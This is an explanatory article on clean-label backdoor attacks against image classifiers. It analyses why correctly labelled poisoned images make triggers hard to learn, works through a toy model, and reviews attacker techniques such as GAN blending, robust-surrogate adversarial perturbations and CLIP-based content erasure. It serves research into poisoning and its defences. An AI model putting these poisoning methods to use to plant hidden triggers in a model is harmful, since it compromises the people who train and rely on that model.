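# Why robust image features hinder the learning of clean-label backdoor triggers

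## Backdoors, correct labels and robust features

A backdoor attack alters a machine-learning model so that it works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, the backdoor trigger. When the trigger is present, the model outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance, the target class. Attackers usually plant this behaviour by slipping altered examples into the dataset, from which the model learns it during ordinary training. In a clean-label backdoor attack, every altered image keeps its correct label, so a person looking through the dataset finds nothing mislabelled. But correct labels also make the trigger harder to learn. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trigger as competing during training with what the images already show, and the model often fails to learn it.

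An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It is trained on labeled images. A loss function measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights, a small batch of images at a time, to reduce the loss. This procedure doesn't specify which part of an image the network should use, so the network can learn to rely on a sticker in the corner as readily as on an animal's snout, provided that this lowers the loss.

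### How wrong labels plant a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave one of the first demonstrations of backdoors in modern neural networks. They began with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They added copies of randomly chosen training images to the dataset, each with a false label and a bright pixel or small bright pattern in the bottom right corner. A 3 with the bright corner might be labelled 7, while the original 3 kept its correct label. The two images differ only in the corner, so the network can fit both labels only by using the corner.

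Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, and the single-pixel trigger failed to produce the false digit in at most 0.09% of cases. Error on digits without the trigger rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a variant where the trigger raised the predicted digit by one, some filters in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

A second experiment used a detector for American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Depending on the sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), the compromised detectors misclassified 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and 87.1% to 90.2% for the compromised ones. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed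 it. A compromised detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In these experiments the attacker also trained the model. Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim had outsourced all of the training, and they sometimes changed training settings to make the poisoned training converge. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), Chen and colleagues showed in 2017 that attacks with false labels work without any access to training, and with far fewer poisoned examples. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry later reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned images among 50,000 were enough (*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, 2019).

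The attack's weakness is its wrong labels. Anyone who opens a photograph of a deer labelled "bird" can see the error, and such files are easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and ran it over a training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. They then ranked the images by loss, which measures how badly each label fits the classifier's prediction. The top 300 contained about 20 poisoned images, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain 0.6 on average. The other 80 or so ranked lower, but a few obviously mislabelled pictures with the same mark in the corner are enough to reveal the attack.

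### Clean-label attacks

The obvious remedy for the attacker is to keep the labels correct. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, distinguish dirty-label from clean-label attacks by where the altered examples come from. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker alters examples from other classes and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters examples that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels.

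Turner and colleagues, who prefer the term "label-consistent" to "clean-label", require that every poisoned image look correctly labelled to a human. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, instead require that the legitimate trainer assign the labels, with no say for the attacker. In practice these definitions mostly cover the same attacks, because an honest labeller who sees an altered bird that still looks like a bird will label it "bird".

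A threat model describes what an attacker can do and know. In the usual threat model for clean-label attacks, the victim assembles a training set from several outside sources, and the attacker alters a limited number of target-class images in it. Yang and colleagues specify that the attacker cannot change the training procedure, the network's architecture or the optimisation. Once the model is in use, the attacker can add the trigger to an input.

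Researchers agree less about what the attacker knows. Turner and colleagues generally assume full knowledge of the architecture and training method plus access to data of the same kind, though they also test a weaker attacker. *Narcissus* (2022), another clean-label attack, needs only representative examples of the target class. Yang and colleagues fix their trigger before seeing any training images. Success rates from these different settings are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same dataset.

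Two measurements appear in nearly every experiment. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. It should stay close to that of an honestly trained model, or the victim will notice. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. Write $f$ for the model, $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger, $x$ for a test image and $y$ for its true class:

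$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[\,f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\,\big]$$

The condition on the right excludes images that already belong to the target class, since the model would put most of those there without any attack. The rate for a model without a backdoor is still not quite zero. A ten-class model with 92% accuracy makes 8% errors, spread over nine wrong classes, so on average it puts a little under 1% of the images from other classes in any given class. Rates of 1% or 2% are therefore hard to distinguish from those of a model with no backdoor.

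The two measurements can also diverge. When Turner and colleagues altered every training image of the target class, the model relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified the entire class whenever the trigger was absent.

### Counting the poisoned images

"One per cent poisoned" can mean two quite different things. Guo and colleagues separate the share of the whole training set that carries the trigger from the share of a single class, which is the class poisoning rate. If the target class has $n$ images out of $N$ in the training set, and the attacker alters only that class, the conversion is

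$$\text{share of dataset} = \text{class poisoning rate} \times \frac{n}{N}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, exactly 5,000 in each of ten classes, according to Krizhevsky's dataset page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Altering 10% of one class therefore changes 500 images, or 1% of the training set. The table adds the five levels that Turner and colleagues tested.

| Images altered in CIFAR-10 | Class poisoning rate | Share of whole dataset |
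|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 300 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,250 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 10% |

The last row is the upper limit for a clean-label attacker, who can poison only images from the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. A dirty-label attacker can draw on the other nine classes.

Papers tend to emphasize the poisoned share of the whole dataset, which is smaller than the poisoned share of the target class and can mislead when there are many classes. Yang and colleagues report one experiment on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, or 520 images. That implies about 130,000 training images, or roughly 1,300 per class if the classes are similar in size, so the attacker altered about 40% of the target class. The same rate on CIFAR-10 would be 200 images, or 4% of the class.

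### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The trigger competes with the rest of the image, and the standard terms for describing the rest of the image come from research on a different problem, adversarial examples. These are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a trained network misclassify them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced them to the kinds of pattern that networks learn from data.

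In their framework a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one across the dataset. How furry an image looks could be such a number. For simplicity there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that for some positive $\rho$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

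Furriness is useful for telling cats from trucks. A useful feature is also robust if the correlation survives the worst change that an adversary may make to each image. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of permitted changes, for example all those that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. The feature is robustly useful, at level $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

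For each image, the infimum (inf) selects the permitted change $\delta$ that most lowers the feature's agreement with the true label. Suppose two features both start with a correlation of 0.8. If small changes can lower the first by at most 0.1, its worst-case value is 0.7 and the feature is robust. If they can lower the second by 2, its worst-case value is −1.2, so the feature is useful but non-robust, and under attack it points to the wrong class.

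A cat's pointed ears are a typical example of a robust feature, because no faint change to the pixels will remove them. A non-robust feature might be a faint, fine-grained pixel pattern that is more common in photographs of cats than in other photographs. People wouldn't see it, and an equally faint change could erase or reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features exist in real image data. They gave CIFAR-10 training images new labels and added to each image a tiny perturbation that made an existing network predict the new label. To a person, the images looked unchanged and the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained on this set still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the classes. Standard training favours any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

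Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions are looser than the intuition behind them. A feature could count as useful and non-robust merely because it combines a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. They argue that their experiments rule this out for the features they found, because a network trained on such combinations would not have done well on normal images.

Papers on backdoors use "robust features" more loosely, for any natural feature that shows the true class, and also use near-synonyms such as "salient features" or "benign features". In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) use the term "ground-truth features", defined only as features related to an image's true class. They link these features to robustness by observing that networks trained to withstand adversarial examples rely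 mostly on them. "Image content" is a safer name for the broader idea, because it leaves open whether robustness itself makes triggers harder to learn.

### Why mistakes count for more in training

In a poisoned training set, the trigger is also a useful feature, and its usefulness can be calculated. If 500 images in CIFAR-10 carry the trigger and are all labelled as the target class, the correlation between trigger and label is about 0.18 when the task is target class against everything else. This holds whether the images really belong to the target class or come from other classes with false labels. Usefulness over the whole dataset therefore cannot explain why dirty-label attacks succeed so much more easily. The two attacks differ in how well the network can fit the poisoned images without the trigger, and training is sensitive to that difference.

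Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each class, and the derivative of the loss with respect to a score is the predicted probability minus the correct answer (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest), as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. For the labelled class, this derivative is $p - 1$, so it is −0.95 for an image at $p = 0.05$ and −0.01 for one at $p = 0.99$, which is 95 times weaker. The full update also depends on how the scores respond to the weights, so this ratio is not exact for any particular weight, but images that the network already gets right contribute much less to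 learning than those it gets wrong. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Well-Classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, regard this as a defect of the loss and propose a replacement in which the derivative stays at −1 however good the prediction. Under ordinary cross-entropy, a deer labelled "bird" keeps producing large updates until the network learns the trigger, while a bird labelled "bird" may stop producing them as soon as the network can recognise birds.

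## Why a correctly labelled image gives the network little reason to learn a trigger

When an attacker puts a trigger on a photograph of a bird and keeps the label "bird", the network can get the label right from either the trigger or the bird's own features. It will learn the bird's features anyway, from the thousands of bird images that the attacker never touched. A false label can force the network to look at the trigger, as Guo and colleagues put it, but when the label is correct the network can classify the poisoned image by the same features as any clean image of its class. Most papers on clean-label attacks start from some version of this account, in which the trigger competes with the image's ordinary features.

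### The competition account

Suppose the attacker adds a small corner pattern to 300 of the 5,000 birds in CIFAR-10, and the victim trains in batches of 50 images, as Turner and colleagues did. An average batch holds five birds, so the network trains on beaks, wings and branches in nearly every batch. Only about one batch in four contains a poisoned bird, so the network trains on the trigger much less often.

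Learning to recognise the clean birds also helps the network classify the poisoned ones, because they are ordinary photographs of birds apart from the trigger in the corner. The loss on the poisoned images therefore falls even during batches that contain none of them. By contrast, the loss on a deer falsely labelled "bird" rises as the network learns from thousands of correctly labelled deer to classify deer as "deer".

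Updates to the network's weights shrink as the loss falls. Once the network recognises birds reliably, a poisoned image of a bird produces only a small update, and part of that update goes to the weights that detect beaks and wings. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the 2019 paper, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry add that the trigger is present in only a small fraction of the images, so it has little effect on training and becomes only weakly associated with the target class.

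The attacker needs the network to associate the trigger strongly with the target label. When the attacker later adds the trigger to a picture of a truck, the rest of the picture is still strong evidence for "truck", and Turner and colleagues point out that the trigger has to overpower all of that evidence. A network can therefore learn something about the trigger and still classify almost every triggered image correctly.

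### A worked example with two features

A toy classifier makes the sizes concrete. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it come from no experiment. The classifier decides between "target class" and "anything else" by adding up two terms:

$$s = w_c\,c + w_t\,t$$

Here $c$ measures how much the image content looks like the target class, $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and $w_c$ and $w_t$ are the weights that training adjusts. The logistic function turns the score $s$ into a probability for the target class:

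$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Every poisoned image has the target class as its label, whether that label is true or false, so its loss is $-\log \sigma(s)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the trigger weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = -\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,t$$

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the loss's derivative from each weight, so each poisoned image increases $w_t$ by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma(s)$. Images without the trigger have $t = 0$ and do not change $w_t$.

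Suppose the classifier has already learned the image content but not the trigger, so $w_t = 0$ and the score comes from the content alone. A typical poisoned image from the target class might score +4, a hard sample from the same class (one that the classifier fits poorly) +0.5, and a mislabelled poisoned image from another class −4.

| Poisoned image | Score from content | Probability of target class | Push on trigger weight | Time until trigger weight reaches 4 |
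|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correctly labelled | +4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 2,930 |
| Hard, correctly labelled | +0.5 | 0.622 | 0.38 | 92 |
| Mislabelled | −4 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 5 |

The mislabelled image starts with a push about 55 times as strong as that of the easy one. The last column gives the consequence over a whole training run. Its threshold is 4 because an image from another class scores −4, and the trigger has to cancel that before the classifier changes its answer. If the content score stays fixed at $a$ and training runs smoothly, the time needed to reach a given trigger weight is

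$$\tau = w_t + e^{a}\,\big(e^{w_t}-1\big)$$

in units in which a constant push of 1 would raise the weight by 1. The easy images need almost 600 times as long as the mislabelled ones, a much wider gap than the initial pushes suggest. As the trigger weight grows, it adds to a score that was already high, so the easy images push less and less. The mislabelled images keep pushing with at least half of full strength until the trigger weight reaches 4.

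In the time mislabelled images take to raise the trigger's weight to 4, easy images raise it to about 0.09. If an attacker then adds the trigger to an image of a truck, a weight of 0.09 raises the probability of the target class from 1.8% to 2.0%.

### What the example leaves out

The toy classifier has already learned the image content before the trigger is introduced. A real network starts training without having learned either the content or the trigger. At that point, every poisoned image changes the network's response to the trigger by about the same amount, whatever its label. The outcome then depends on which of the two the network learns first, and the toy example assumes that it learns the content first.

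In practice the trigger is often quick to learn. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, tracked the loss on poisoned and clean training images and found that it generally falls faster on the poisoned ones. For BadNets, which uses a simple pixel pattern, the loss on poisoned images was not lower than on clean ones. *BackdoorBench* also reports smaller gradients on poisoned images as their number grows, which it interprets as a sign that the model learns them more easily. These experiments compare attacks, trigger strengths and poisoning rates, but do not compare correct with false labels. They suggest that the network does not always learn a trigger more slowly than image content, and that a trigger, once learned, shrinks the updates just as image content does.

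The example also gives the classifier a ready-made trigger detector, $t$. A convolutional network has to learn its own filters to detect the trigger, from examples in which the trigger may not be visible. Many training procedures crop and flip images at random. When Turner and colleagues did this, a trigger in a single corner became essentially ineffective, even on images they had altered to strengthen the attack. The competition account isn't needed to explain that failure. The example also leaves out weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step and can make a slowly growing trigger weight stall well short of 4.

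The toy classifier's most serious simplification is that the trigger adds the same amount to the score of a bird as to the score of a truck. A real network could learn to treat the trigger as a sign of "bird" only in pictures that already look like birds, or only in pictures that look like nothing in particular. There is some evidence for the second possibility. The toy classifier predicts that erasing the image content should help the trigger, since a score of 0 leaves a larger push than a score of +0.5. Yet when Turner and colleagues added heavy random noise to the poisoned images, the attack stopped working. They suggest that a weak association with the trigger is enough to classify an image with no visible content, but has little effect on a clear photograph.

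### One trigger, with correct and with false labels

The clearest evidence for this account is a baseline experiment by Turner and colleagues. They added the black-and-white, three-by-three-pixel corner pattern from BadNets to images of the target class and changed nothing else. They repeated this with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, poisoning from 20 images up to the whole class. With 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. They describe the attack as ineffective below 300 images.

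About 75 poisoned images had been enough when the labels were false and the classifier was also a residual network. With correct labels, the success rate did not exceed one half for nine of the ten classes, even with nearly 17 times as many poisoned images. The difficulty also extends beyond that pattern. In 2026, Yang and colleagues still describe earlier attacks with fixed triggers as much less effective under the clean-label constraint when the attacker can poison few images.

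The pattern is evidently learnable, so the experiment shows that the restriction to correctly labelled images causes the failure. It does not show how, and there are at least two possible explanations besides competition.

Weaker triggers may explain why some clean-label attacks need more poisoned images, but they don't explain every case. *Mithridates* (2023), a work on auditing training pipelines for backdoors, argues that every extra demand on an attack reduces the signal available for learning. On this view, clean-label attacks need more poisoned images because the altered image has to stay very close to the original. This is reasonable for attacks with faint triggers, and Turner and colleagues found that fainter patterns needed more poisoned images. But it can't explain their baseline, in which the pattern had full contrast whether the labels were true or false.

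The other candidate explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that clean-label training doesn't match the test. Researchers measure an attack's success on images from other classes with the trigger added. A dirty-label attack trains the network on the same kind of image, such as a deer or a truck with the trigger and the label "bird". In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears only on birds during training. The network could learn the trigger thoroughly and still fail to apply it to a truck, because it had no training examples in which the trigger and the rest of the picture indicated different classes.

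Competition and missing practice both predict a low attack success rate, so the baseline result doesn't show which one is responsible. If competition is the only cause, the network's internal response to the trigger is weak even on birds, whereas if missing practice is the only cause, the response is strong on birds and almost absent on trucks. The attack success rate covers only images from other classes, so it doesn't measure the response on birds.

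### How the network fits poisoned images when an attack works

Turner and colleagues examined the training process, but only for successful attacks. They had slightly altered the target-class images before adding the trigger, to make the content harder to classify. In the case they discuss most fully, the poisoned images were 300 automobiles. They recorded the loss on these images with and without the trigger over 100,000 training steps.

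The poisoned images had about the same loss as clean images, and often a much lower one, when the trigger was present, but their loss without it stayed high throughout training. The model relied on a few pixels in the corner to classify these photographs correctly, and it misclassified them when those pixels were gone. The loss curves for the other nine target classes showed the same pattern.

This is direct evidence that the model relied on the trigger. Here the competition also ran the other way, with the trigger hindering the learning of image content. The model classified its training images correctly, so it had evidently fitted thousands of other pictures, including difficult ones, and it probably could have learned to recognise the altered automobiles as well. But the trigger had already lowered their loss, which shrank the updates that would have taught the network their content. The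 same thing happens in the toy classifier if the trigger weight is large from the start, because $1-\sigma(s)$ is then close to zero and the poisoned images barely change the content weight.

Two comparisons would strengthen the case. The altered images were meant to be hard for any network, so part of the high loss may come from the alteration itself. A model trained on the same altered images without the trigger would show how large that part is. The more important comparison is with the baseline, in which the images were unaltered and the attack failed. There the account predicts that the loss stays low after the trigger is removed, because the network is using the content. Turner and colleagues give loss curves only for the altered images. A low loss is likely anyway in a model that recognises most unmarked birds, so it would be more informative to measure how much the trigger lowers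 the loss on the unaltered images. If it hardly lowers the loss, the network has not learned the trigger. If it lowers the loss a great deal, missing practice becomes the better explanation.

These curves also don't measure the gradient on whatever part of the network detects the trigger. The middle step of the account, in which the updates fade before the network has learned to respond strongly to the trigger, therefore rests on the arithmetic of the loss function. That arithmetic holds for a single image, but it is uncertain whether its effect outweighs everything else that happens as a deep network trains, such as the order in which its filters form.

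The effect of random crops and flips also supports this account. They made a single-corner trigger useless, but often raised the success rate of a trigger that stayed visible under those changes. Turner and colleagues, who tested this on only one class, frogs, conjecture that the crops and flips make classification harder, so the network relies more on the trigger. If they are right, an attacker benefits from anything that keeps the loss on image content from falling quickly, even when it applies to the whole dataset.

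### When every image of the class carries the trigger

Image content loses its advantage when every training image of the target class carries the trigger. Turner and colleagues put the trigger on all 5,000 of these images, and the model could no longer recognise the class without it. Clean accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points, according to the earlier version of their paper, which is about the drop expected if a model misclassified every image of one class in a ten-class test set. When a quarter of the class or less carried the trigger, clean accuracy did not visibly change.

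The difference between those levels fits the competition account well. With 1,250 poisoned birds, there are still 3,750 without a trigger, and the network can fit those only by learning what birds look like. It can then use that knowledge on the poisoned birds too. When all 5,000 are poisoned, the network can fit the whole class without learning anything about birds. The trigger looks the same every time and never appears with another label, whereas birds vary in shape, colour and background. The network learned the trigger and largely ignored the bird features, although they were still present in every image.

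The clean images of the target class provide much of a model's protection. They keep the image content useful whatever happens on the poisoned images, and an attacker who poisons only part of the class cannot remove them. This also helps explain why the class poisoning rate matters more for clean-label attacks than the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary photographs. Turner and colleagues report it for their attacks in general, most of which altered the images before adding the trigger. If a model is trained only on altered birds, its accuracy on normal birds could fall somewhat for that reason alone. The alterations also made the image content a weaker alternative to the trigger. Turner and colleagues attribute the failure to complete reliance on the trigger, and the loss of a whole class is hard to explain otherwise, but they give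 no separate accuracy figure for a fully poisoned class of unaltered images.

### The claim of "antagonistic effects"

In *Not All Samples Are Born Equal* (Pattern Recognition, 2023), Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the network learns the target class from both the class's robust features and the trigger, and that learning the robust features undermines learning of the trigger. They call this "antagonistic effects" and propose that the attacker poison hard samples instead of random ones. Zhu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, cite this as an established result, using the term "ground-truth features" instead of "robust features", and add their own experiments.

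Zhu and colleagues took 100 ImageNet classes, with 500 training images each, and poisoned 80% of one class, or 400 images. They then compared two existing attacks with false and with correct labels. WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture, succeeded on 76% of test images with false labels and 2% with correct ones on VGG-16, an older and larger network. On ResNet-18, a small residual network, the rates were 41% and 1%. ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, stayed below 2% on both networks with either kind of label. Image content cannot help the network fit poisoned images with false labels, so ISSBA's trigger was too hard to learn at that poisoning rate under any labels. Zhu and colleagues attribute its failure with correct labels partly to ground-truth features, but only the WaNet comparison helps show whether those features hinder learning of the trigger.

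They also argue that such failures occur partly because triggers that vary from image to image are harder to learn than fixed ones. When they turned the patterns of both attacks into fixed triggers, the success rate rose at every poisoning rate, by more than 30 percentage points at the lower ones. A low success rate can therefore come from either a trigger that is hard to learn or strong image content.

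To show that ground-truth features are strong, Zhu and colleagues tried to damage them. They used an adversarially trained network, one trained to resist small worst-case changes, to compute perturbations that target the features such networks rely on. They added these to every training image, changing each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 255. Accuracy on normal test images fell from 86.0% to 76.7% for VGG-16 and from 79.8% to 64.8% for ResNet-18, so the perturbed images still contained most of what the networks needed.

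However, this experiment used no trigger. It shows that image content is difficult to erase, which the claim of antagonism requires, but it does not measure how that content affects the learning of a trigger. A direct test would weaken the content in steps and record how well the network learns the same trigger each time.

Varying the strength of the trigger comes closer to such a test. Zhu and colleagues strengthened the WaNet warping while keeping the labels correct, and the success rate on ResNet-18 rose from 1% to 14%, then 40%, and 60% at the highest setting, though the images were visibly distorted by then. They call the effect of trigger strength mild, which seems an odd description of WaNet's rise from 1% to 60%. The result fits a competition between the trigger and the image's features in which either can win. Amplifying ISSBA's pattern by a factor of up to eight raised its success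 rate only from 0.9% to 1.5%, which again suggests that the network can hardly learn this trigger.

All of these ImageNet results come from networks that had already been trained on the full ImageNet collection before Zhu and colleagues continued training them on the 100 classes. Such a network can already recognise the target class when it sees the first poisoned image, much like the toy classifier with its score of +4. The results therefore show well how little a trigger gains once the content is familiar, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a network learns the content and the trigger together from scratch. The earlier training on undistorted images also makes it less surprising that accuracy survived when the later training images were distorted.

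On a set of face photographs, with networks trained from scratch, WaNet with correct labels reached 14% on VGG-16 and 10% on ResNet-18, against 72% and 29% with false labels. Correct labels still weaken the attack greatly, but the trigger clearly has some effect. A model without a backdoor got about 80% of these faces right, and its errors, spread over 19 wrong people, would put only about 1% of the other faces in the target class. The two datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference to pretraining. Still, the pattern is consistent with familiarity with the content mattering, and familiarity is different from robustness. Gao and colleagues' wording combines the two, and the WaNet results would look the same if robust features hindered learning of the trigger only because the network had learned those features first.

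## First response: weaken the image content

An attacker who accepts the competition account can change little except the content of the poisoned images. The labels must stay correct, the attacker cannot alter the clean images of the target class, and a stronger trigger is easier to notice. Guo and colleagues call weakening the content of the poisoned images "suppression of discriminant features."

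The toy classifier shows why weakening the image content could help an attacker. The push on its trigger weight depends on how a poisoned image scores, not on whether the label is true. If the attacker alters an easy bird until its score falls from +4 to 0, the time needed to raise the trigger weight to 4 drops from about 2,930 units to about 58. At a score of −4, the time drops to 5 units, the same as for a deer falsely labelled "bird". An image that the classifier scores as a deer but a person recognises as a bird would therefore let the attacker train the trigger as quickly as a false label does, while keeping the label correct.

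Turner and colleagues generalize this, arguing that a backdoor attack succeeds only if the poisoned images are hard to classify without the trigger. *FFCBA* (2025), a later clean-label attack, starts from a similar diagnosis, that the triggers of dirty-label attacks are much weaker than an image's natural features, so the model doesn't learn them. If the problem is relative strength, though, the attacker could either weaken the image's features or strengthen the trigger.

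### Blending and adversarial perturbation

Turner and colleagues weakened the content in two ways. One uses a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to turn lists of numbers, called latent vectors, into realistic images. A path between two latent vectors gives a gradual transition between two pictures. For a target-class image $x_1$ and an image $x_2$ from another class, they searched for the vectors from which the generator $G$ comes closest to reproducing each picture:

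$$z_i = \arg\min_{z}\,\lVert x_i - G(z)\rVert_2$$

They then replaced $x_1$ with an image part of the way along the path:

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\,z_2\big)$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blended image is the generator's copy of the original, say a frog, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the generator's copy of the other image, say a horse. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two weights, but the paper's pictures follow the order given here.) The attacker adds the trigger to the blended image and keeps the label "frog".

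The other method uses a surrogate model, here a classifier trained in advance. It looks for the small change that most increases the surrogate's loss on the correct label:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ is the surrogate's weights and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Adversarial perturbations like this are usually meant to fool a model that is already trained. In this method the victim trains on the perturbed images, and the method relies on the fact that a perturbation that misleads one network often misleads others.

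The surrogate was a robust (adversarially trained) model. Turner and colleagues say they chose it because, when $\varepsilon$ is large, its perturbations are more likely to resemble "the target class". The phrase is confusing because the image already belongs to the attacker's target class. Judging by their later discussion, they probably mean that the perturbation adds recognisable features of the class towards which it pushes the image.

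The framework of Ilyas and colleagues suggests a further reason. A perturbation that misleads an ordinary network may change only faint non-robust patterns and leave the beak and wings intact, so the victim's network could still learn from them. To mislead a robust network, the perturbation has to interfere with the features that robust networks rely on, which are closer to what people see.

### What the altered images achieved

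The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and the fully visible corner trigger. Turner and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.2 for blending and $\varepsilon$ to 300 for perturbation. $\varepsilon$ is measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 5 on a scale of 255.

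With 75 perturbed images, or 1.5% of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for five of the ten classes. With the same trigger on unaltered images, it passed 50% for only one class, even with 1,250 images. The labels were also the same, so the perturbation must account for the difference. This is the best evidence for weakening the image content, although 75 images were too few to reach 50% for the other five classes.

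Turner and colleagues also varied the degree of blending for deer and the size of the perturbation for aeroplanes. In both cases, larger changes made the attack more successful, as the competition account predicts. But they also made the labels less plausible, so the researchers compromised on limits at which every image they inspected still matched its label.

Mixing the pixels of two photographs, without a generator, also beat the unaltered baseline, though it helped less than blending in latent space. Perturbations from a surrogate with a different architecture and training data were less effective but also beat the baseline.

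Weakening the image content did not make up for a faint trigger. For the dog class, 75 perturbed images were no longer enough once the researchers reduced the trigger's contrast, though the attack still worked with 300 or more.

### Why perturbation beat blending

Blending and perturbation both make images hard to classify, but perturbation worked better, especially when the researchers allowed large changes. Turner and colleagues suggest that blending produces blurry pictures without clear features of any class. As with their heavily noised images, the network can then fit the training data by associating the trigger only weakly with the label, and this weak association fails on clear photographs. A perturbed image contains features of a wrong class, visible or not, so the network has to learn a response to the trigger strong enough to outweigh them.

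The toy classifier ranks the two methods in the same order, since an image that scores −4 produces a larger update to the trigger weight than one that scores 0. But the rival explanation, that clean-label attacks fail because the network never trains on images in which the trigger and the content disagree, predicts the same order. A bird image with added traces of a deer, a trigger and the label "bird" contains this disagreement. The success of perturbed images therefore shows that altering the content helps, but not whether it helps by weakening a competing feature or by adding the disagreement.

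### Making the whole dataset harder

Data augmentation makes image content harder to fit across the whole training set. In Turner and colleagues' test on frog images, random flips and two-pixel crops made a single-corner trigger useless but strengthened a trigger that stayed visible after these changes. The two triggers had performed about equally well without augmentation, so the gain came from the augmentation rather than the trigger's layout.

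Augmentation also raised accuracy on ordinary test images from 87% to 92%, so the network became better at recognising image content as well as more responsive to the trigger. Better recognition of content therefore does not always mean a weaker backdoor. This is consistent with the competition account, in which the outcome depends on how quickly the loss on the poisoned images falls during training, not on how good the network finally becomes.

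Turner and colleagues conjecture that harder classification makes the network rely more on the trigger. Memorisation is another possible explanation. A network trained on the same 75 unchanged photographs about 100 times can fit them by their individual details. Random crops make those details less reliable and leave the trigger as the feature that all the photographs share. With results for only one class, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

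A further experiment used all ten classes, augmentation, and a trigger with much lower contrast. The attack worked with 300 or more perturbed images. Wherever the success rate exceeded 20%, showing the trigger at full contrast at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. These networks had learned the trigger far better than their success rates on faint triggers suggested, but the content of the test images had outweighed it.

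### Erasing content with CLIP

Turner and colleagues generally assumed an attacker with access to data like the victim's. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, consider an attacker who has only part of the training data and so can't train a good surrogate on all of it. They turned to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. CLIP can score how well an image matches a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". Given one phrase for each of $C$ classes, it produces a list of $C$ scores, $f_{\text{CLIP}}$, and the method looks for a faint change $\delta$ that makes the scores as equal as possible:

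$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon}\Big\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(x+\delta) - \big(\tfrac{1}{C},\dots,\tfrac{1}{C}\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

Turner and colleagues' perturbation moves an image away from its own class, usually into another, whereas this one is meant to produce an image that matches no class better than any other.

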